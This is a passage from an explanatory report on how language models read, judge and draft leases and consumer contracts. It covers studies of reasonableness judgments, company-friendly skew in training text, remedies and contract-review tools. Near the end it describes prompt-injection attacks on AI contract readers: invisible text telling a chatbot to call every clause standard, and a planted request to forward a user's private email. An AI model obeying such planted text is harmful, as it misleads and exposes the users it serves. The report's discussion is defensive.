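Accident law also separates common practice from reasonable care. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1903 that common practice may be evidence, but "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence". In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models follow legal principles like this one or the intuitions of ordinary people. He repeated three experiments that had earlier been run on people, this time using models, and collected about 10,000 answers.

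Arbel gave a model each case in a new session, so that it couldn't adjust its judgment of one case to match another. In one version of each experiment, the model played a person with a particular age, income, personality and political leaning, and in the other it answered as an ordinary assistant.

In the first experiment, Arbel gave seven models the cases from a study by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger. Jaeger's participants read about four accidents and judged whether someone who had skipped a precaution was negligent. Either 90% or 10% of people took the precaution, and it was either cheap enough to be worth taking or too expensive. Jaeger combined each participant's verdict and confidence into a 21-point score.

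| Who judged | Extra blame when the precaution was common | Extra blame when it was cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants | 4.98 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Models playing a person | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models with no role | 8.50 | 6.75 |

People and models both gave more weight to what others do than to cost, the reverse of what legal textbooks teach. Six of the seven models weighted them this way when playing a person. But common practice moved the models' scores almost twice as far as it moved people's. A model that judges contracts this way might call a landlord's clause reasonable because other landlords use it. Arbel didn't test this, and a precaution that most people take for safety is quite different from a clause that most landlords impose on tenants.

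The second experiment, originally by Roseanna Sommers, was about a shopper who buys something only to earn reward points. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is, and in the other, about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the shopper, yet undermined the shopper's consent less. Seven of the eight models matched people on each of these comparisons, but they rated the shopper's consent much lower than people did in both versions.

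The third experiment is closest to the question of contract terms. In it, a company promised a customer there was no fee, but its fine print allowed a charge of $2.99 per payment. Sommers and Furth-Matzkin had asked ordinary people and a group from the Harvard and Yale law schools to rate the fee from 1 to 7. Both groups rated it highest on whether a court would enforce it, lower on whether the customer had consented, and lowest on fairness. All eight models gave the same order when playing ordinary people, so they didn't treat an enforceable fee as a fair one.

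Five of the eight models were closer overall to the ordinary people than to the lawyers, but that could easily be chance. On enforceability, the models' average rating didn't differ significantly from that of the ordinary people, who thought the fee more enforceable than the lawyers did. This similarity is useful to a regulator who wants to predict how the public will read a contract, but a customer who wants to know whether they have to pay needs the lawyers' answer. The models were somewhat further from the ordinary people's ratings when they weren't given a persona, which is how most people use a chatbot.

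Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters. He wants judges to use models to check their own intuitions about ordinary people, but he wants humans to decide what people ought to do.

Patel and colleagues compared models with people more directly by asking 26 models and about 250 people for a reasonable figure for each of 25 quantities, including Tobia's 13. Another 250 or so people gave ideal figures. The models' answers usually fell within the range of the human answers but often varied much less. For the notice a landlord gives before entering for repairs, almost every model answer was 24 hours, while people's answers varied and tended to be longer. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a flexible standard like a fixed rule.

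Some of the models' answers also favoured companies more than people's answers did. The median model answer let an employer stop a former worker from joining a competitor for 12 months, compared with 6 months for people. For the share of profits a carmaker should spend on additional safety features, the models' answer was 5% and people's was 15%. But the models allowed a builder less in unexpected costs than people did, which favours the customer. The researchers didn't design the questions to detect a bias towards companies, so this is only a hint of one. If such restrictions on workers usually last 12 months, the models may have given the usual length even though the question was about a reasonable one.

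### Reporting a custom or endorsing it

There is a good case for telling people which terms are common. A tenant who knows that nearly every landlord in the city uses a clause can focus on negotiating one the landlord might change. If a third of companies don't require arbitration, a customer who wants to avoid it can look for one of them. Hardly anyone can make these comparisons alone, and in earlier work Arbel (2022) listed such benchmarking among the things AI contract readers could do for consumers.

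Calling a term "standard" can sound like recommending it. Nearly three-quarters of the Boston leases in *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* had at least one unenforceable clause. A tenant told only that such a clause was normal could easily conclude that it was binding.

Furth-Matzkin's experiments in Massachusetts show how much a tenant can lose by believing this. In the first, she asked people what they would do if a neglected roof leaked on a television. Of those whose lease acknowledged the landlord's liability, 2% said they would pay for the damage without contacting the landlord. The figure was 16% when the lease didn't mention liability and 23% when it contained the void disclaimer. The 2% was only about three people, so the exact ratio between the groups is uncertain. But much of the harm seems to come from tenants not knowing their rights, even when the lease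 says nothing false. A chatbot doesn't fix that if it describes a clause as common and leaves out the law.

In the second experiment, Furth-Matzkin offered 105 people a $2 bonus for correctly answering whether the landlord had to pay. They could look up the answer online.

| What the lease provided | Searched online | Thought the landlord had to pay | Thought so after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
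| Landlord is liable | 66% | 89% | 87% |
| Nothing about liability | 91% | 72% | 73% |
| Landlord is not liable (void) | 57% | 32% | 52% |

Only 6% of people who read the void clause and didn't search gave the right answer. Among those who did search, nearly half still got it wrong. Participants chose whether to search, so some of the difference may come from what they already believed. Most searches took ten minutes or less.

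The third experiment, with 405 people, is the best evidence on what a chatbot could do about this. Furth-Matzkin told some of them that the landlord had to make repairs and couldn't disclaim liability for negligence. Among people whose lease had the void clause, this information cut the share who would have paid for the damage themselves from 22% to 5% and raised the share who expected to win in court from 25% to 74%. Among people whose lease didn't mention liability, it cut the share who would have paid from 13% to 3%.

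A chatbot could give the same information in two sentences. Real tenants might benefit less than the participants, who were only imagining a dispute, because real tenants may worry about annoying the landlord. Furth-Matzkin also cites research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people were reluctant to pursue a claim even when they knew the clause against them was legally doubtful.

None of the participants heard that the clause was common, so the experiments don't directly test the effect of saying so. Researchers could tell one group only that many leases contain the clause, and another that many leases contain it but it is void. If the first group gave up more claims than people who heard nothing, then mentioning only the custom would be harmful. For now, the evidence supports telling people about both the custom and the law.

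This doesn't solve the problem of clauses that are harsh but lawful. An American customer of the shop that overcharged by $30 may have no right that a chatbot can point out. The chatbot can still explain that the clause is common, probably valid, and likely to make a small claim not worth bringing, without calling it reasonable.

### Could models make common terms more common?

Models might also change the customs they report. Kolt imagines a model that has learned from company-friendly contracts and gives a company-friendly answer to every question. It would have been right on 71% of his 155 questions about terms that favoured one side, not far below GPT-3's 77%, but wrong about every term that protected consumers.

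If such a model drafted contracts, they might be even more one-sided than the ones it learned from. Companies would publish them, developers would collect them as training text, and the next model would learn from a worse sample. Kolt calls this risk "compounding bias" but doesn't claim to have observed it.

Models make a common term more common only if they use it more often than existing contracts do. Suppose 64% of leases charge the tenant for repairs, and models write half of all new leases while people write the other half by copying the existing mix. If the models also reproduce the mix, the share stays at 64%. If they always choose the most common term, the share among new leases rises to 82%, and then to 91% in the next round if everyone copies only those new leases. Under the same assumptions, a clause that starts at 40% falls to 20% and then 10%. Whether this helps or hurts tenants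 depends on how fair the most common term is.

Chatbots' advice could have a similar effect even if they draft no contracts. If chatbots tell tenants that a clause is standard, fewer tenants will object, and landlords will have less reason to drop it.

Common terms might also shape public opinion. Hoffman (2016), in *From Promise to Form*, ran experiments with over 1,000 American adults aged 18 to 90. Younger people, who had made more contracts online, were more likely to think that someone can legitimately give up rights in writing, and that the law is unforgiving to people who break contracts. If experience with online contracts caused this, people may come to see common terms as fairer just because they keep agreeing to them. A model that learned from their opinions would then have another reason to call the terms reasonable. But Hoffman compared people who already differed in age and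 experience, so he couldn't show that the contracts had changed their views.

Some evidence supports the separate steps of the loop. At least one AI company's terms appear to mention Netherlands County, a place that a model invented, and anything on a public web page can end up in training data. Shared forms can also spread harsh terms without AI. In Philadelphia, shared lease forms generally gave tenants worse terms than the leases they replaced. Kolt notes that developers could filter out machine-written text, but that such text is becoming harder to detect.

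Nobody seems to have measured the whole loop for contracts, in which models learn from published contracts and write new ones that later models learn from. One small piece of evidence suggests that the loop could make the training text less one-sided. GPT-4's terms for Fun App were milder than those of most large companies, so publishing many contracts like that would have this effect.

A better test would follow the same companies for several years, using archived copies of their terms. Researchers could ask which companies started drafting with a model, and when, then check whether their terms moved towards what that model writes by default. They would need a comparison group that still used lawyers or older templates, because new laws and court decisions can change everyone's terms at once.

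## What could correct the skew, and at what cost?

Developers could change the text a model learns from, train it to answer differently, or build checks into the tools people use to read and write contracts. Researchers have measured how well some of these checks work. They have also tested a way of labelling training text, though not on contracts. The case for the other remedies rests mainly on reasoning and on experiments in other fields. Every remedy needs a standard to correct towards, and the legal default is usually the easiest to verify.

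### Changing the mix of training text

The most direct remedy is to train a model on more text that companies and landlords didn't write. This could include statutes, official model leases such as Maine's, forms that both sides negotiated, and templates from tenants' groups and unions. A developer can collect more of these documents or upweight them by showing the model the same ones several times.

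In the earlier example, tenants' groups wrote only 10 of every 100 leases, and the clause charging the tenant for repairs had a probability of 64%. If each group kept using the clause as often as before, tenants' groups would have to account for a third of the leases to bring this down to 50%:

(2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.1) = 0.5

The developer would therefore have to count each tenants' lease 4.5 times, so that the 10 leases carried as much weight as 45.

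This makes the model less accurate about the market. The clause is still in 64% of the leases, but the model's estimate is now only 50%. A tenant who asks whether other landlords are likely to offer better terms would get an overly optimistic answer.

Good documents are also scarce. If all 50 American states published a model lease of 10,000 tokens, the leases would total 500,000 tokens, while the web sample that Wettig and colleagues sorted had 1.2 billion tokens of legal notices. Many of those notices aren't leases, but a developer would still have to repeat the model leases many times or generate variations on them. Tice and colleagues changed how models behave as AI assistants by generating documents that made up about 1% of the training text. Statutes are much more plentiful than model leases, but like tenants' guides, they would probably improve a model's answers more than its drafts.

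Removing duplicate boilerplate takes little compute, and it would stop a landlord association's form from counting thousands of times. But it also removes helpful boilerplate. If the law requires every lease to include a notice in fixed wording, the filter will delete nearly all copies of that notice. Deduplication also removes information about how common each term is, a drawback it shares with upweighting.

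### Labelling documents by source

Labeling contracts by who wrote them might let a developer change the model's default without distorting what it learns about the market. If "landlord association" appears above some leases and "tenants' union" above others, a model can learn what each group usually writes instead of blending them into one idea of a normal lease.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple method that puts the web address of each document's source, such as en.wikipedia.org, above the text for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses documents without addresses, so that the model also works for people who don't supply one.

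Labeling training documents with their web addresses could save money. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, averaged over nine tasks. Labels for a document's quality, or for its topic and format, did not speed up training. These experiments measured general ability, so they don't show whether labels would change how a model treats landlords and tenants.

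A web address often shows who drafted a contract, since a tenants' union is unlikely to publish landlords' forms except to criticise them. Addresses are less useful for the Securities and Exchange Commission's database, where contracts from thousands of companies share one address. A developer could label the type of drafter directly, but that label would be closer to a topic or format label, so it might not make training faster.

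Labels can also make a model worse when the prompt is short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages whose rules the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they inferred it about as well and did better on the tasks that followed. If the same is true of contracts, labels would help someone who uploads a whole lease more than someone who types a one-line request for a new one.

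Labels alone wouldn't change the model's default either. Without a label, the best forecast for the repair clause is still 64%. Somebody has to choose a label when the model is in use, for example by setting a drafting tool to treat every request that names no side as a request for an official model lease. That choice is visible and easy to change, unlike one that a developer has built into the training mix.

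### Balanced examples and written rules

Post-training is cheaper to change than pretraining. A developer could collect a landlord's question and a tenant's question about the same clause, have a model write two answers to each, and train it on lawyers' judgments of which answer is better. If each comparison took 20 minutes, covering 500 clauses would take about 333 hours and cost $50,000 at $150 an hour. That is a very small expense for a large AI company, but the comparisons might cover only one state's law.

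Equal numbers of examples for each side don't guarantee equally good advice, because the raters could still prefer answers that sound like a landlord's lawyer. The raters would need a checklist for each side, like the one in the experiment on training text described earlier.

Developers also write rules for their models and train the models to follow them. Several general rules in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) apply to advice about contracts. A model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". By default, it must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user believes. It may also push back when a request seems to be against the user's interests.

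Under the rule on withholding information, a model that tells a Massachusetts tenant that a repair clause is common should also say that the clause is void. The rule also covers misleading third parties, and the clause would mislead the tenant, so a model drafting for a landlord should arguably warn against including it.

However, the rules on agendas and withheld information are mostly about deliberate behaviour, and a skew from training text doesn't require intention. The skew could be reinforced by another rule, that when a topic has several perspectives, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Nearly every large consumer company accepts warranty disclaimers, while most customers have never published an opinion on them. A model that judged acceptance by the amount of text on each side would give the companies' view too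 much weight.

OpenAI also lets businesses that build on its models override the default of objectivity. One of its examples is a chatbot that follows instructions to argue against affirmative action, though the user may not know about those instructions. A letting agency could presumably have its chatbot explain leases from the landlord's point of view, as long as the chatbot didn't break OpenAI's policies on deception. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, which outsiders must not customise in ways that introduce biases or omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI also forbids its models from pursuing revenue for the company, which matters if someone asks ChatGPT about OpenAI's own terms.

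OpenAI has updated the rules twice since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update was mainly about teenagers, and the August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false premises. This clarification could help a tenant who wrongly assumes that the lease makes them responsible for a repair and asks for the cheapest way to pay for it.

A more specific rule could require a model to say which party a term favours whenever the term departs from the legal default. For the repair clause, the model might tell either party that the clause favours the landlord and that Massachusetts law gives the landlord the duty to repair anyway. Answers would be a little longer, and the model would have to know the law. OpenAI would probably accept this rule more easily than one that favours consumers. Its *our approach to the model spec* explains that the company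 doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules it writes for them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced tests that measure how closely the models follow them. A paired-role test on contracts would be a useful addition.

### Asking for the side and looking up the law

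A tool can also correct a model's answers during use. *ContractNerd* (Sinkala, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reviews leases and employment contracts using Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The user uploads the contract and chooses its type and the state. The tool compares a lease with a complete New York lease to find missing clauses, then checks each clause against stored regulations, rates its risk and suggests better wording.

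The search for missing clauses is valuable because the model-drafted leases discussed earlier disadvantaged tenants largely through omissions. For example, the tool checks whether a lease includes a procedure for returning the deposit, which GPT-4's lease for Bob Brown lacked.

Sinkala and colleagues tested ContractNerd and three commercial tools on 102 lease clauses that had led to lawsuits. About a third of the clauses were unenforceable. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's "unenforceable" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of unenforceable clauses it caught.

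| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNerd | 85.3% | 78.1% | 75.8% |
| goHeather | 74.6% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| Legly | 61.3% | 58.2% | 55.6% |
| YesChat | 53.9% | 52.1% | 49.8% |

ContractNerd's percentages are consistent with the tool catching 25 unenforceable clauses, missing 8, and wrongly calling 7 enforceable clauses unenforceable. A tool that called every clause enforceable would have been right about 68% of the time, more often than Legly or YesChat, but it would have been useless to tenants.

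The difference in accuracy between ContractNerd and goHeather was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The test also compared whole products, not the same model with and without the stored regulations, so it can't show how much looking up the law helped. Six reviewers, only one of them an expert in contracts, separately compared the two tools' explanations of 26 clauses and preferred ContractNerd's overall.

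Having the right law isn't always enough to judge a clause. New York caps late fees at $50 or 5% of the monthly rent, whichever is less. ContractNerd called a flat $50 fee enforceable in most contexts. That is correct for an apartment that rents for $1,500 a month, but at $900 the cap is $45. The tool mentioned the cap, but it would need to know the rent to give the tenant a definite answer. Someone also has to keep the stored regulations up to date for every state.

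Accurate explanations don't always help. ContractNerd suggested letting tenants withhold rent if the landlord breached the "warranty of habitability", the duty to keep a home fit to live in. Clayton Gillette, a contract law professor who reviewed the results, thought this would confuse the average tenant.

One reviewer suggested letting users select whether they are the landlord or the tenant. This would take almost no effort, and a chatbot could get the same information by asking one question. OpenAI's rules tell models to ask for clarification where appropriate but to avoid trivial questions. The user's side is hardly a trivial detail in a request for a lease, but Escher and colleagues found that chatbots often fail to ask for essential facts.

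A tool could also review the lease twice, once as the landlord's lawyer and once as the tenant's, and show the user both lists of concerns. This would roughly double the computation, which is small for a single lease. It should help when a model can identify a problem but includes it in only one side's review. It would help much less with an unusual clause that the model misinterprets, since the same error would probably appear in both reviews.

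### Finding unfair terms automatically

People can also use a separate system to look for unfair terms, whether a person or a model wrote the contract. *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection* (Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of detector on 142 sets of online terms. Legal experts had marked the sentences that were potentially or clearly unfair under EU law, in nine categories such as arbitration and limits on liability.

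The first kind of detector was mainly BERT-type models, small language models that classify text instead of writing it. The researchers trained these on 85 of the documents. The second kind was seven general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which worked from written instructions and, in some tests, a few examples. The final test used 22 documents.

The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

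F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it for each of the nine unfair categories and for fair sentences, then averaged the ten results, so rare categories counted as much as common ones. The best BERT-type model, Custom-LegalBERT, scored 0.78. The general-purpose models' scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Model | One prompt for all categories | One question per category, no examples | Topic first, then fairness |
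|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Codestral 22B | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Law-Chat 7B | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the better of two results, one with short examples and one with long ones. In this method, the model first decided whether a sentence was about a topic such as arbitration, and judged its fairness only if it was. This worked best for six of the seven models, probably because it stopped them from flagging sentences unrelated to any of the categories. Some models also flagged harmless details. For example, they often marked a sentence as unfair when it only described how an arbitration would start.

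Mistral Nemo raised fewer false alarms with the two-step method, but it also missed more clauses. When it answered one question per category, its average recall was 81% and its F1 score was 0.26, so many of its warnings must have been wrong. With the two-step method, its F1 score rose to 0.62 and its recall fell to 59%.

The small classifiers were also much faster, taking one or two milliseconds per clause, compared with one to five seconds for the general-purpose models on the same two graphics cards. The documents average about 267 sentences, so a classifier could check a whole document in about half a second, while a general-purpose model would need between 4 and 22 minutes. Training a classifier took less than half an hour, but only because lawyers had already labelled the documents. Those labels can become outdated as companies change their wording.

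These results don't show that classifiers would beat today's best models. Even the largest general-purpose model in the test was small, and the researchers had to compress the models to fit their hardware. The best of them still scored close to the classifiers, and scores generally improved with size.

The test also involved less judgment about fairness than its name suggests. In five of the nine categories, the experts marked every relevant sentence as unfair, so a system could do well just by recognising the topic. Such a system is still useful for finding clauses that a person should read, but its score doesn't show that it can tell a fair power to change the terms from an unfair one.

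Detectors could be most useful to public agencies. EU consumer agencies can order companies to remove unfair terms but have too few staff to read every company's terms. If detectors helped agencies order more removals, companies' published terms would improve, and later models would learn from better contracts.

### When a correction goes too far

A model can also overcorrect and treat the drafter's enforceable terms as invalid. Suppose a New York lease requires 60 days' notice before the tenant moves out, and the rent is $1,500 a month. ContractNerd called such a clause enforceable in most contexts. If a chatbot tells the tenant that the clause is void and 30 days is enough, the tenant might leave a month early and owe another $1,500.

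ContractNerd may have made a mistake of this kind with a clause in which the tenant gave up the right to a declaratory judgment, a court ruling on the parties' rights. The tool labeled the clause prohibited by law and recommended removing it. Gillette doubted this, because he thought that a landlord couldn't force a tenant to give up the right, but that the clause might be enforceable if the tenant agreed to it. If he is right, a tenant who believed the tool might sign the lease assuming the clause had no effect, and lose the chance to negotiate it.

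False alarms would probably make up a larger share of ContractNerd's warnings on an ordinary lease than they did in its test. The tool wrongly flagged 7 of about 69 enforceable clauses, or 10%, and caught 76% of the unenforceable ones. If a lease had 40 clauses and two were unenforceable, the same rates would produce about 1.5 correct warnings and 3.9 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be wrong. The real figure may be lower, because the test clauses came from court cases and were probably harder to judge than most.

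A tool that is too cautious about calling clauses void has the opposite problem. Arbel warns of "overcompliance", in which people obey unenforceable terms because an AI summary didn't say they were unenforceable. Summaries can also leave out protections or make a harsh term sound mild. Arbel's *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* found that language models made contracts much shorter and easier to read and generally kept the important points, but sometimes understated, omitted or misreported a clause.

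How certain a tool needs to be depends on what the user will do with the answer. A tenant who asks a landlord to delete a clause that turns out to be valid risks little, but one who withholds rent because of the same mistake could be evicted. A tool could therefore flag every clause that might be void, but advise the tenant to check with a lawyer or a tenants' organisation before breaking one. Landlords need accurate answers too, since one who is told that a lawful clause is void may give up a protection they are entitled to.

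### Contracts written for AI readers

Companies may change their contracts once they know that customers use AI to read them. Arbel and Becher (2022), in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, warned that sophisticated parties could exploit these tools because it is hard to inspect how the tools work. In a shorter essay, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, they mention adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail, and consider the law poorly equipped to detect or deter them.

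The crudest way to manipulate a chatbot's reading of a lease would be to add invisible text instructing it to describe every clause as standard. Under OpenAI's rules, models should not follow instructions in quoted text, web pages or other material they read unless someone with authority has told them to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article that contains a planted request to search the user's email and forward private information. The model should do neither and should point out the request.

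A company could also influence the summary without hiding anything. It could run 50 versions of a liability clause through the most popular chatbots and publish the one that gets the mildest summary. All 50 might have the same legal effect, and a customer would see nothing suspicious in the one the company chose. A rule that chatbots must ignore planted instructions wouldn't help, because the clause wouldn't contain any.

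Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, also expects companies to use vaguer grounds for refusing a claim, such as "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", because a chatbot can easily argue about a precise exclusion. The customer, and therefore the chatbot, often lacks the facts to challenge such a judgment. He expects stricter procedures too, with short deadlines and more paperwork. If he is right, detectors trained on today's harsh wording could miss the new wording, and tools for tenants and consumers would need to track deadlines as well as flag unfair terms.

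AI readers may not help people who don't use them. The informed-minority hypothesis depends on sellers offering everyone the same terms, but Arbel notes that companies might give worse terms to people without AI readers. Courts and policymakers could make this worse if, as Arbel and Becher worry, they assume that consumers can now understand contracts and relax their scrutiny too early.

Even correct advice does little for a customer who can't act on it. Hoffman describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent after she complained about laundry machines that had been broken for two years. She used ChatGPT to write a letter that cited the state's rent rules, and the landlord fixed the machines. Hoffman thinks the letter worked partly because she could credibly threaten to complain to the state housing agency. As AI makes such letters almost free, he expects companies and landlords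 to give them less weight and to look more at whether someone files a complaint or hires a lawyer. He would therefore put money into state insurance regulators and make small claims courts easier to use.
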